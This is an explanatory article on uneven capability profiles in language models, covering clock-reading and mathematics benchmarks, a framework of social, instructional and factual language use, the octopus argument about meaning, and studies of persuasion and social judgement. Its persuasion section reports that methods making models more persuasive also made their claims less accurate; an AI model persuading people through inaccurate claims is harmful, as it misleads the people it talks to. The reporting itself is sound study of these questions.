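# Uneven capabilities in language models: why a system can succeed at one level of a task and fail at another

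## What an uneven capability profile is

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, have uneven abilities. They outperform nearly everyone at some tasks and fail at others that most people learned as children. A much-repeated example comes from the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). In 2025, Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, which was enough for a gold medal. It worked in ordinary language and within the 4.5-hour limit. Yet the best model on ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks, got 50.1% of them right, compared with 90.1% for people.

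OpenAI's GPT-5.4 High, which held the top clock score, is not the system that won the medal, so the two figures describe the field rather than any one model. But the same chapter of the Index has equally stark gaps within single models. Gemini 3.1 Pro came within half a point of the best human expert on MMMU, a test of college-level questions about diagrams, charts and tables, with a score of 88.2%, but it read only 32.2% of the clocks correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 led the Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two answers, but read only 8.9% of the clocks correctly.

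(The 50.1% is probably a slip. The body of the chapter has 50.6%, as does its web version, Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance*. ClockBench has 180 clocks, and every model's score in the chapter's chart works out to a whole number of them. 50.1% does not.)

### Where clock reading stands now

Models have improved quickly at reading clocks. When Alek Safar launched ClockBench in September 2025, the best of eleven models read 13.3% of the clocks correctly, compared with 89.1% for a group of five people. A year later, the best of 36 models, GPT-5.6 Sol Max, scored 66.7%, compared with 90.7% for people, according to the mid-September newsletter post *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026). The gap narrowed from about 76 percentage points to 24.

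The mistakes were odd in size as well as number. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*, a report on the 2025 launch, gave a median error of three minutes for humans and an hour for the best model. The weakest models were off by about three hours, the error expected from random guessing on a twelve-hour dial.

Researchers now use models to read clocks, though they don't rely on the models alone. In *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026) had to check the times shown in a large number of computer-generated clock pictures. They chose GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 because of their ClockBench results, then added a specialised clock-reading network and three human annotators because such models are unreliable on precise geometry. In *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) had two current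 models read clock pictures independently, and the models agreed on 96.0% of the dials in the main study. The models could have made the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't establish accuracy, but they would be unlikely to agree that often if they were mostly guessing.

So anyone who repeats the clock example should put a date on it. A more recent contrast, from October 2026, involves a single model, GPT-6 Astra. Its developer, OpenAI, reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that it scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. On Humanity's Sixth Sense, a test of 522 questions about pictures and video clips of everyday scenes, it scored 53.6%, the best result among 25 models, while people scored 93.1%, according to the Russian news report *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026). One type of question asks whether a car will fit through the gap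 between two parked ones. People who build such tests look for things that humans find easy and models get wrong, so each new test is good evidence that gaps remain but poor evidence of how common they are.

### What a language model is

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). To write, the program draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers. Most current models also accept pictures, which the program first converts into the same kind of numbers it uses for words.

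Developers usually train such a model in three stages. In the first and largest, called next-word training or pre-training, the program predicts each word in an enormous body of text from the words before it. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the program gave to the word that came next. If the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the program gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1. If it gave "Paris" 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. After each batch of text, an algorithm slightly adjusts the program's internal numbers so that the penalty would have been smaller. The formula is the same whether the next word belongs to a date, a polite phrase or a step in a recipe. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6*, the safety document for the model of that name, lists the sources of its training data as the public internet, partner companies, and users,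 human trainers and researchers.

After pre-training, a model can continue text but does not reliably respond to requests. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. In the second stage, developers therefore train it on conversations and on instructions paired with suitable replies.

The third stage is reinforcement learning. The model produces whole answers, which are scored by a person, a second model or a simple rule, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, made the rule-based version famous. Its developers had it produce a group of answers to each question and compared them against fixed rules. According to Stanford HAI, this removed the need for labelled data or a separate critic model. Rule-based scoring works best where a rule can check whether an answer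 is right, as with the final number in a mathematics problem, so it is one possible cause of uneven capabilities.

### Scores and profiles

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare models. ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* page describes four kinds of question. The model has to decide whether a clock shows a valid time and, if so, report it; add or subtract an amount of time; turn one of the hands by a given angle; and convert the time to other time zones. Each of the 180 clocks comes with all four questions, for a total of 720. A percentage on the leaderboard is only the share of items that a model got right under the scoring rule.

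A score also depends on how the model was set up. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports a large difference on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official test software, and 38.3% once OpenAI turned on two settings, one that preserves the model's earlier reasoning from turn to turn and one that condenses a long history. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher number, but the model was the same in both runs, and someone who saw only the first score would have recorded a much greater weakness in its profile. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI published curves instead of single scores, showing how results change with the amount of reasoning the model does before it answers.

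A system's capability profile is its set of scores across a list of abilities or tasks. The term appears in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that also offers an index of unevenness. The profile depends on which list is used. Morris and colleagues consider lists of broad mental abilities, such as memory and reasoning, which have only ten or twenty entries and are easy to read but can hide a severe failure on a narrow task. For example, an average for "visual ability" would hide a failure to read clocks. Lists of practical skills can instead be too long to read as a profile, since one European catalogue of occupational skills has about 14,000 entries.

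### Three kinds of unevenness

A model's capabilities can be uneven **between tasks**. GPT-6 Astra, for example, does well at research mathematics but badly at everyday scenes. This is what most people mean by uneven AI, and what a capability profile usually shows.

A single reply can succeed at one level of a task and fail at another. It may be friendly and factually correct, for example, but give bad advice. A question that circulated online in early 2026 asked whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash to wash the car. The trade magazine R&D World reported that 42 of 53 models said to walk. Such a reply can be polite and correctly say that the distance is short, but anyone who follows it arrives without the car. Each model answered only once, so the count doesn't show whether a model fails consistently or just happened to fail that time.

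This kind of unevenness is easy to measure in image generators, though they are a different sort of system from language models. Güzelant and colleagues asked four older generators for clocks showing particular times. The pictures could pass for photographs, so a judge who scored only realism would have missed that fewer than 1% had both hands within six degrees of the right position. Newer systems do better. Cazzaniga asked 20 current generators for images of three clocks showing three stated times, and 34% of the images had all three correct. In many of the rest, the clocks tended towards 10:10, the time on nearly every watch in an advertisement. A couple of the generators drew every requested time correctly.

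**Between repeated attempts at the same task.** A model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tests how well models interpret scientific images, and every model tries each of its 161 tasks three times. The leader in November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon, was right all three times on 103 of them. Artificial Analysis found that models solve similar numbers of tasks at least once, but the top scorers solve them more consistently. Levytam (2026) reported in *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability* that Google DeepMind has since published a benchmark for this consistency, which tests models on simple questions across retries and slight variations.

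An average hides this last kind. Suppose one model always solves the same two thirds of the tasks and never the others, while a second has a two-in-three chance of solving any task on each attempt. Both average 67%. But if each task is attempted three times, the first model solves 67% of the tasks all three times, and the second only about 30%. A user can learn which tasks to avoid with the first model, but has to check every answer from the second.

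### Where the word "jagged" comes from

The observation is older than language models. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that computers could be superhuman at some demanding tasks while struggling with seemingly basic ones. High-level reasoning took relatively little computation, as Morris and colleagues summarise the point, and low-level perception took a great deal. This became known as Moravec's paradox, and a machine that does olympiad mathematics and misreads a clock fits it rather well. Other cases fit less well. GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, handled complex language tasks from a few examples and was unreliable at simple arithmetic, which is hardly a matter of perception. (That particular failure is history, as the olympiad result suggests.)

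In a 2023 study of consultants working with GPT-4, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues described this unevenness as a "jagged technological frontier" between the tasks that AI can do and those it cannot. The frontier is jagged because it does not follow how hard people find the tasks, so two tasks that look equally difficult to a professional may fall on opposite sides.

In July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, posted about "jagged intelligence", applying the image to models rather than to tasks. His example was a question that leading models of the time got wrong: whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. He contrasted this with people, whose abilities tend to grow together from birth to adulthood. He did not think the problem was fundamental, but he thought solving it would take more work at every stage of building a model, not only bigger models. The clock scores give his view some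 support, since a failure that looked basic in 2025 had shrunk by two thirds a year later. But he was describing a general pattern, and progress on one famous test cannot show whether that pattern is fundamental. The two phrases have since become interchangeable. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) uses "jagged intelligence" for the clock example in the technical chapter and "jagged frontier" on the summary page.

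### Jagged compared with what?

Jaggedness is the degree to which a system's capability profile departs from the human pattern, so it is always measured relative to people, as Morris and colleagues state explicitly. They compare models with groups of people because no single person is equally good at everything. Even a group has strengths and weaknesses, and they consider a model smooth if it has the same ones.

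How uneven a profile looks depends on which people the system is compared with. Morris and colleagues distinguish ordinary adults from experts, and the contrast between the olympiad and the clocks involves both. An olympiad gold medal measures a system against the most gifted teenagers in the world, while ClockBench measured it against five people who could tell the time. If both tasks were measured against ordinary adults, the system's mathematics would be further above the human level and its profile would be even more jagged.

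A pocket calculator's abilities are far more uneven than any language model's. It multiplies eight-digit numbers without error but cannot read a clock. This surprises nobody, because nobody takes its arithmetic as a sign of wider ability. People do make that inference about language models, because the reply about the car wash is as fluent as a good proof.

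## Three levels of language use: social signals, instructions and facts

The chatbots that advised walking to the car wash could be polite, and they were right that it was close, but their advice was bad. A reply does several jobs at once, so judging it only as a whole would hide these differences. Each job is a level of language use with its own test of success.

Social signals are language used to show attitude, standing or goodwill, and they succeed when the hearer finds them fitting. Instructions are meant to bring about an action, and giving or following one succeeds when the action has the intended result. Factual statements are meant to convey how things are, and they succeed when they are true and answer the question.

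A greeting works if it pleases the hearer, because she judges whether it was fitting. A recipe works only if the cake rises, however much the cook enjoyed reading it. A statement is true or false regardless of what the speaker and hearer believe. Bad instructions and false statements can therefore please everyone for a while.

### One message, three tests

Suppose Maya is hosting a dinner and writes to her friend Tom, who is coming early to help: "So glad you'll be here! Could you bring some chairs in from the shed? There'll be nine of us and I only have four."

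At the social level, Maya's note succeeds if Tom finds it friendly. The first sentence and "could you" both help, though the same words might seem overfamiliar to a waiter she had hired for the evening. As an instruction, the note succeeds if at least five more chairs are at the table by dinner; it isn't enough for Tom to agree. As an exchange of facts, it succeeds if the numbers are right. If Maya has forgotten that her brother is bringing two children, Tom can do exactly what she asked and there will still be too few chairs.

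Tom's response has to pass the same tests. Say there are six chairs in the shed.

| What Tom writes and does | Fitting? | Enough chairs? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Can't wait! There are six out there, so that's plenty." He forgets to fetch them. | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Nine minus four is five." He brings five. | No, too curt | Yes | Yes |
| "Of course! I'll bring all eight." He brings all six. | Yes | Yes | No |
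| "Yes, I could." He brings none. | No | No | Yes |

In the last row Tom has treated a request as a question about his abilities. His answer is true, and it is useless.

A chatbot can't carry chairs, but at the level of instruction it can give advice that a person will act on, or carry out a task in text or through other software, such as drafting Maya's note or ordering chairs from a hire company. In either case, the test is whether the result is what was needed, so a courteous confirmation doesn't help if the hire company delivers five chairs on the wrong day.

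### Where the distinction comes from

In an essay first published in 1923 and reprinted in *Magic Science and Religion and Other Essays* (1948), the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski contrasted talk people use to get work done with talk they use to keep each other company. His example of the first was a fishing party on a coral lagoon. A lookout sights a shoal and calls out, the canoes stop and take up their positions, and the men shout short phrases such as "Pull in" and "Lift the net" as they drive the fish. The words make sense only to people who know the nets and the routine.

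Malinowski used the term phatic communion for speech in which "ties of union are created by a mere exchange of words", such as gossip around a fire after work. A remark about the weather tells nobody anything new, and a polite expression of sympathy can help create these ties even when the speaker doesn't feel it. Malinowski also noticed a difference between working talk and gossip that matters for language models. Working talk depends on what is going on around the speakers, while gossip creates its own situation, so there is little outside the conversation for the words to match.

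Scholars have since used "phatic" to describe both language that creates bonds between people and language that keeps a channel open between them. Zuckerman separates these two uses in *The Phatic Communication and Communion*. Someone on a bad telephone line who asks "Can you hear me?" is checking the channel. The question isn't social signalling, since it shows no particular attitude or goodwill.

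In *Closing Statement* (1960), the linguist Roman Jakobson described six functions of language. He took three from an older model by Karl Bühler, namely expressing the speaker's attitude, appealing to the hearer, and referring to whatever the talk is about. These line up fairly well with social signalling, instruction and factual exchange, though social signalling also includes the relationship between the two people. Jakobson added contact between speaker and hearer, talk about language itself (such as asking what a word means), and attention to wording for its own sake, as in poetry.

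Jakobson also gave a reason for treating instructions separately from facts. We can sensibly ask whether "he drank" is true, but not whether the order "Drink!" is true, so instructions need some test other than truth.

Jakobson's example of the speaker's attitude was an actor from Stanislavsky's theatre in Moscow. At his audition, the actor had to say the Russian for "this evening" in forty ways, each expressing a different emotional situation. He later recorded about fifty versions for Jakobson's research, and Moscow listeners correctly identified most of the situations from the sound alone, although all the versions would have looked the same if typed.

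The philosopher J. L. Austin, in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), distinguished saying something from what the speaker does in saying it, such as promising or warning, and from the effect on the hearer. When Tom writes "Of course", he makes a promise, and Maya can hold him to it. Someone who asserts something also makes a commitment, because they should be ready to justify it. David Schlangen (2023), in *On General Language Understanding*, doubts that such commitments can exist without a person somewhere behind them. A chatbot's "of course" may please Maya as much as Tom's, but it is unclear whom she could blame if nothing happened.

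The psychologist Herbert Clark treated conversation as joint action in *Using Language* (1996). On his account, as Schlangen summarises it, the point of understanding is to build common ground, the knowledge that both people can take as shared. They do this by confirming, questioning and correcting as they go. Tom's best reply may therefore be "Does nine include you?" By asking, he could prevent a mistake, but he hasn't yet brought any chairs or stated any facts, so someone who judged only this first reply would miss its value.

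### The octopus argument

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) use the contrast between social talk and practical talk to argue that language models cannot learn meaning from text. The paper won the prize for best theme paper at ACL, a leading conference on language technology. In *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, Guerzhoy (2024) recommends that undergraduates study the argument together with the natural objections to it.

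In the story, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and text each other through an undersea cable. An octopus that has never seen the islands taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at finding patterns and eventually learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day it feels lonely, cuts the cable and starts replying in B's place. The question is whether A will notice.

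Whether the octopus can pass as B depends on what A wants to talk about. A and B have spent many evenings exchanging trivial notes about their days, and the octopus could probably keep this up. Bender and Koller give a reason close to Malinowski's. Such notes have a mainly social purpose, so they have to be coherent as text but don't have to match the details of life on the islands.

Then A invents a coconut catapult. She sends B detailed instructions for building one, and asks how his turned out and what he would improve. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, but it can still send the kind of praise that B used to send when A described something she had made. Bender and Koller accept that A might find this reply meaningful, but only because she would be supplying all of its meaning herself. The reply succeeds at the social level but has no content at the other two,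 since A asked for results and suggestions and received neither.

Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to turn them into a weapon. The octopus fails here because a useful answer requires matching words to real objects, as well as reasoning and some invention. A can read warmth into vague praise for her catapult, but a vague reply about sticks won't help her defend herself.

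Behind the story is a more formal argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and communicative intents, the purposes for which people use those expressions. Bender and Koller write it as M ⊆ E × I. Each member of M is a pair (e, i) that joins an expression e to an intent i. One such pair joins "Could you bring some chairs in?" to Maya's wish that Tom fetch chairs. To understand e is to work out i, and intents are usually about something outside language.
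2. A model trained only on text sees expressions. It never sees the intents or the objects.
3. A learner cannot recover a relation from data that contain only one side of it.
4. So the model has not learned meaning, and a sensitive enough test will show this.

### Is understanding a single thing?

*The Singleton Fallacy* (Sahlgren and Carlsson, 2021) criticizes how meaning is defined. The fallacy is to assume that a word such as "language", "meaning" or "understanding" refers to one uniform thing, when it covers a family of related things. People do many things with language, and no one is equally good at all of them.

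Sahlgren and Carlsson give the example of a person who walks towards a door with a heavy load and calls out "Door!" One hearer might reply "Yes, it is", which is correct. Another might open the door. A third might take the load, misreading the literal request but still meeting the need. Sahlgren and Carlsson distinguish several kinds of understanding that could be involved: using the word coherently in sentences, picking out a door, interpreting what the speaker wants, and doing it. The hearer who only says "Yes, it is" shows some of these but misses what the speaker wants.

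Sahlgren and Carlsson also argue that, by Bender and Koller's definition, a simple scripted program that phones restaurants to book tables would seem to understand language more fully than a model with near-human reading comprehension scores, because the program can sort what the restaurant says into a short list of intents. They call the comparison nonsensical, since no single scale covers both systems.

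This is a good objection to an all-or-nothing verdict and the main reason to judge the three levels separately. But it doesn't show that text is enough for every kind of understanding. Sahlgren and Carlsson agree with their opponents that no text-only model, however large, can by itself follow instructions in the sense of acting in the world.

But A asked the octopus for words she could act on, not for it to fight the bear. A system with no arms cannot pick up a stick when told to, but it could in principle give someone else instructions that work. Their concession therefore leaves the hardest part of the octopus story open.

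### Does text contain only form?

The premise that text shows a learner only one side of the relation becomes doubtful when we consider what people put into text. Julian Michael (2020), in *To Dissect an Octopus*, examines an example that Bender and Koller proposed. A model learns from all the correctly written Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers store their work, but sees no record of what happens when the code runs. It must then give the output of a program. Bender and Koller thought this plainly impossible.

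However, programmers also publish unit tests, short checks that state what a piece of code should return, so the training text includes some of the results of running code. For example, a test for a function called `twice`, which doubles a number, might read `assertEquals(twice(4), 8)`. A model in training has to predict what follows the comma, and the best way to do that across thousands of such tests is to work out what the function does.

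Bender and Koller replied that the developers would have to equip the model to recognise and interpret unit tests, which would give it partial grounding, meaning some connection between the symbols and what they stand for. Michael answers that nobody has to point the tests out, because they come up as ordinary cases of predicting the next word. He seems right, and the example isn't unusual. Text contains a lot of information about the world because people mostly write about things that exist or happened.

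Colour is a harder case. Michael imagines that the octopus has learned from text how all the colour words are ordered from light to dark, from warm to cool and from saturated to washed out, but doesn't know what any of those terms mean. It comes ashore, and A shows it what counts as light, warm, saturated and so on. It can then pick out lavender, although nobody has shown it anything lavender. Michael says it learned the word partly underwater and partly on land.

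Bender had accepted something similar in an online discussion at the conference, where she wrote that a learner with a "toe hold" outside language could combine it with the structure of text and get a long way. On this view, text alone still cannot supply all meaning, but the question is now how large the toehold has to be, and Michael thinks it could be quite small.

Some critics propose doing without A's demonstrations. Suppose that colour words are related to each other in text much as colours are related in the readings of a camera. A system with both the text and the readings could match the two patterns, as someone can line up an unlabelled map with an aerial photograph. This may well work for some parts of the vocabulary, but it requires camera readings, which an octopus with only a cable doesn't have.

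Most current chatbots have something like the photograph, since they learn from pictures as well as text. Their developers also train them on people's ratings, which add information about which answers suited the raters, and on automatic checks, which add information about which answers were right. So even if the premise is true of the octopus, it no longer describes the systems people use.

### Would a test expose the octopus?

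Bender and Koller tried their examples on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. It gave no coherent advice about the bear and failed at simple arithmetic. They argued that such sums were beyond any pure language model, but this proved wrong within the year. Michael reports that the blogger Gwern Branwen tried several of the prompts on GPT-3, which had learned from text alone. It answered the arithmetic questions correctly and, with some coaxing, gave reasonable-sounding advice about the bear. Today's chatbots routinely answer both kinds of request without coaxing.

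One explanation is that language models have read more than the octopus. Sahlgren and Carlsson agree that an octopus that had overheard only A and B couldn't say much beyond what those two discussed. They then imagine that it had also tapped a transatlantic internet cable for twenty years. That octopus would have come across a great deal about bears, so a reasonably creative answer about sticks seems less far-fetched.

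Michael is less impressed by the bear advice than this might suggest. The episode was supposed to show someone anticipating what A needs and inventing a solution in a new situation, but GPT-3 may only have roughly reproduced the sort of guidance that the US National Park Service publishes. He also stresses that Bender and Koller meant the story as an illustration. They claimed that a text-only system would fail *some* sufficiently sensitive test, and no list of passed tests can refute that. This makes the thesis much less useful to anyone who wants to know what a particular model can do.

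The failures also prove less than they seem to. GPT-2 was trained to continue text as a web page might, and web pages that begin with a cry for help don't always continue with good advice. Michael gives a similar case from BERT, an early Google model that filled in missing words. For "A robin is not a ___", its top two guesses were "robin" and "bird". This doesn't necessarily show ignorance, because BERT had learned to predict what people write, and people seldom write down what is obvious. "Pigs fly" may well be more common in print than "pigs walk". A model can do badly on truth because nobody has trained it to be truthful, whatever else it may have learned.

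A fairer version of the bear test would ask about something that no text contains, such as which of A's two sticks is stronger, but B, who has only A's message, wouldn't know that either. Many fluent English speakers couldn't improve a coconut catapult. The test mixes up knowledge of a language, of the world and of one particular situation, so a failure doesn't show which was missing. A sensible friend would ask A how long the sticks are and how near the bear is, and a chatbot can ask the same questions.

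### What survives of the argument

The octopus argument has been a poor predictor of what language models would be unable to write. The claim that no meaning can come from text also looks too strong, given the evidence from unit tests and colour words. The weaker claim that a learner needs some link to something other than text before it can identify a coconut still stands, but nobody has established how big that link must be.

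The catapult episode has held up much better. People readily find meaning in fluent language, even when they know that simple rules produced it, a tendency called the ELIZA effect after a 1960s chatbot. A's satisfaction with the praise is good evidence that the praise was fitting, because the social test measures her satisfaction, but it is no evidence that anyone built the catapult. This is true however the system learned, so it applies to the latest chatbot as much as to the octopus. Success at the social level is a poor guide to the other levels because the hearer can make up for a weak social reply by reading meaning into it, but she can't correct a wrong measurement that way.

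Michael adds that, however the dispute over meaning is settled, a model trained on text might be storing as fact what encyclopedias report, what most people believe, what American schools teach or what the news has covered. These overlap heavily with the truth and with each other, but they also disagree, and there is no reason to think that the model keeps them apart or treats the truth differently. Whoever builds or uses the system has to supply that standard. This is less of a problem for social signals, because what people usually say to each other is a fair guide to what they find fitting.

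Neither point settles whether a system that passes at all three levels really understands. That depends on how much an ability must have in common with human understanding to count as understanding.

### Can the levels be separated?

The three levels can be tested separately, but a message can't be divided into them, because the same words usually serve more than one purpose. Jakobson thought that hardly any message has a single function, and that messages differ in which function dominates. The last sentence of Maya's note states two facts, but she included them to tell Tom how many chairs to bring.

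*What A Situated Language-Using Agent Must be Able to Do* (Schlangen, 2023) gives an example in which someone offers coffee and the other person answers, "It's late." The answer states a fact, presumably a true one, but its purpose is to accept or decline the offer, depending on whether the speaker wants to stay awake. A hearer who only checks the time will confirm the fact but still not know whether the speaker wants coffee.

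Failures also spread from one level to another, though not equally in every direction. If Maya gives too low a number of guests, there will be too few chairs. If Tom mistakes her request for idle curiosity, there will be none. If she is rude, he might stay at home. But a wrong number doesn't make a warm note seem less friendly, at least until someone notices the mistake, so a reply can be pleasant to read and still cause problems when someone acts on it.

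A chatbot may give bad advice because of an error at another level, such as getting a fact wrong or mistaking a request for comfort for a request for a plan. In the car-wash case, the stated distance was correct, but the advice failed because the model left out the purpose of the trip.

### Is there an order of difficulty?

The octopus manages small talk, gives a passable reply about the catapult without understanding it, and fails when asked for help with the bear. This could suggest that social signalling is easy and instruction is hard. Jakobson might seem to support that view, since he thought that keeping up contact was the first function of language that infants acquire, and the only one that people share with talking birds. Malinowski likewise regarded the written statement of facts and thoughts as a late and specialised use of language.

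Schlangen arranges types of language use along two dimensions, interactivity and shared context. Interactivity is high in live conversation and low in a printed article. Old friends in the same room share a lot of context, while a textbook's author and readers share very little. When interactivity and shared context are both low, the writer has to spell everything out, because the reader can't interrupt and may not know the background.

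Children first learn language face to face with the people who look after them, where there is a lot of interaction and shared context. They reach technical writing only through years of school. Language technology has gone the other way. It began with formal writing and, as Schlangen observed in 2023, was only then moving towards conversation. He is careful not to draw too much from this, but it does undercut any single ranking of language use by difficulty, because machines started with what people learn late and find hard. He also pointed out that the large general benchmarks of the time all tested language with little interaction and little shared context, so good scores on them were weak evidence of ability in the kind of language use that children learn first.

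The octopus has an unusually easy version of social talk. People speaking face to face interpret speech while it is still arriving, nod or murmur to show that they follow, and ask for a correction when they don't. They also use gestures, faces and tone of voice, as Jakobson's actor did. The cable removes all of this, and A has no reason to suspect that anyone but B is writing to her. Phatic communication covers very different tasks, from an infant's babble to a typed remark about the weather.

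Each level therefore has easy and hard cases. Thanking someone for a present is easier than writing to a friend after a bitter quarrel. Instructions for boiling an egg vary much less than instructions for repairing a leaking boiler, which depend on the boiler. Two factors seem to predict difficulty for a language model better than the level does: how much of the relevant situation is in the text it has, and how far the hearer can make up for what is missing. The octopus story looks like a ranking of the levels because it starts with a case where both factors are favourable and ends with one where both are unfavourable.

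The same goes for facts. A language model's training text will have included the capital of France thousands of times, but not the number of chairs in Maya's shed. Tom can open the door and count them, but a model can only ask or guess unless it has a camera or a message from someone who has looked.

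## How language models perform at each level

### What people ask chatbots for

People mostly write to chatbots for information or for help with a task. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used software to sort a representative sample of conversations from ChatGPT's consumer plans, so no researcher read the messages. *How people are using ChatGPT*, OpenAI's summary of the study, reports that 49% of messages were "asking", 40% "doing" and 11% "expressing".

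*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) uses and defines the same three categories. In "asking" messages, the user wants information or advice to become better informed or make a decision. In "doing" messages, the user wants ChatGPT to perform a task, such as drafting a report. "Expressing" covers all other messages.

These categories loosely resemble factual exchange, instruction and social signalling. Asking covers both facts and instructions, so it includes "When did the Berlin Wall fall?", which needs a true answer, and "How do I stop this tap dripping?", which needs advice that stops the drip. A later paper with the same main title, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), applied the categories in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, where questions about how-to, health and current affairs fell mostly under asking.

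Doing is closer to instruction, since the user gives an order and the model carries it out, but the product may be a social signal. One of the classifier's examples is a request to make an email more formal, which succeeds if the email's reader finds the new version fitting. Expressing is a leftover category that, in the four countries, consisted largely of self-reflection, venting, religion and messages about relationships. Since some doing requests also depend on social skills, the 11% figure understates how often people rely on a chatbot for them.

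People also switch languages depending on the purpose of the message. In Pakistan, 88.6% of "doing" conversations were in the dominant language, compared with 73.9% of "expressing" conversations. Tests in a single language may therefore miss more personal conversations than practical ones.

*Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions* (Shelby, Diaz and Prabhakaran, 2025) offers a finer division, based on 1,193 public conversations. It distinguishes procedural guidance from information seeking, and has separate categories for social interaction and for talk about the conversation itself, such as telling the model to play a character or complaining about its last answer. This division fits the three levels better, but of the two studies, only the ChatGPT one shows how common each kind of request is.

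### Social signals: passing for a person

In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of UC San Diego ran a version of the Turing test in which a judge chatted by text with a person and a machine at the same time, then said which was the person. The experiment had 284 participants, and each pair of chats lasted five minutes. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time. A perfect imitation would score 50%, so judges found GPT-4.5 more convincing than the real people.

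Both models had instructions to play a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without this persona, they passed as human in only 36% and 38% of games, while ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, passed in 23%. The models could produce the right tone but didn't by default, so a tester who had left out the persona would have concluded that they couldn't pass.

A test based on five minutes of small talk between strangers resembles the easy case in the octopus story. Neither side needs anything from the other, and a vague answer can be mistaken for shyness. The test shows that a model can avoid sounding wrong, but not that it can comfort a friend or settle a quarrel.

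### Social signals: changing someone's mind

Persuasion draws on all three levels, but like a greeting, its success depends on its effect on the hearer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with human persuaders. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people they tried to persuade.

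In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with either a model or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured the effect by comparing the final ratings with those of people who had chatted with GPT-4o about something neutral.

The researchers set up the comparison to give the human persuaders a good chance. One group came from roughly the top tenth of a tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another consisted of 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

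The table shows each group's effect and the models' lead over that group, in percentage points. The 95% interval is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | Models' lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 | 6.7 to 9.7 |
| Best of the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 | 4.1 to 7.1 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 | 3.1 to 6.1 |
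| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 | 2.5 to 5.7 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters returned and spent eight hours with a tool that let them argue with the model that had beaten them. They could also see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness improved too little to distinguish from chance.

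Normally a model wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). Word for word, the models were about as persuasive as very good humans and won by writing far more, so it is hard to credit their lead to tact or a better sense of the other person.

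Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether persuasion led to action. In their last experiment, models were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. However, the canvassers had to work by text, which is not how most of them usually canvass.

None of these outcomes depends on whether the persuader told the truth. An earlier paper, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

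### Social signals: judging what is fitting

Researchers can also ask a model directly which reply suits a situation. In *NICE*, Qi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) wrote 137 short social scenarios set in China, each with three responses to rank from best to worst. An answer counts as correct only if the full ranking matches the experts' ranking. They tested five models in April 2026, along with 14 Chinese adults who had at least some university education.

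Overall, the models outscored the people, 75.1% to 70.4%. Their lead was largest on social responsibility, which includes protecting private information, and they also did better at using emotional information. Communication was the only one of eleven areas where people were clearly ahead, scoring 51.8% to the models' 42.8%. The interval for that nine-point gap runs from 0.8 to 17.0 points, so the true gap could be trivial or large.

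The most striking gap is in multi-turn conversation, one part of the communication score, where the models trailed people by 52.4 percentage points, with an interval from 28.6 to 75.7. But the communication area has only twelve questions for six such parts, or about two each. The average also combines opposite results, since Claude Opus 4.7 got every multi-turn question right and Qwen3.6-plus got every one wrong. And the models only ranked replies that someone else had written, rather than holding a conversation themselves. The result therefore can't support a general claim that models are bad at long conversations.

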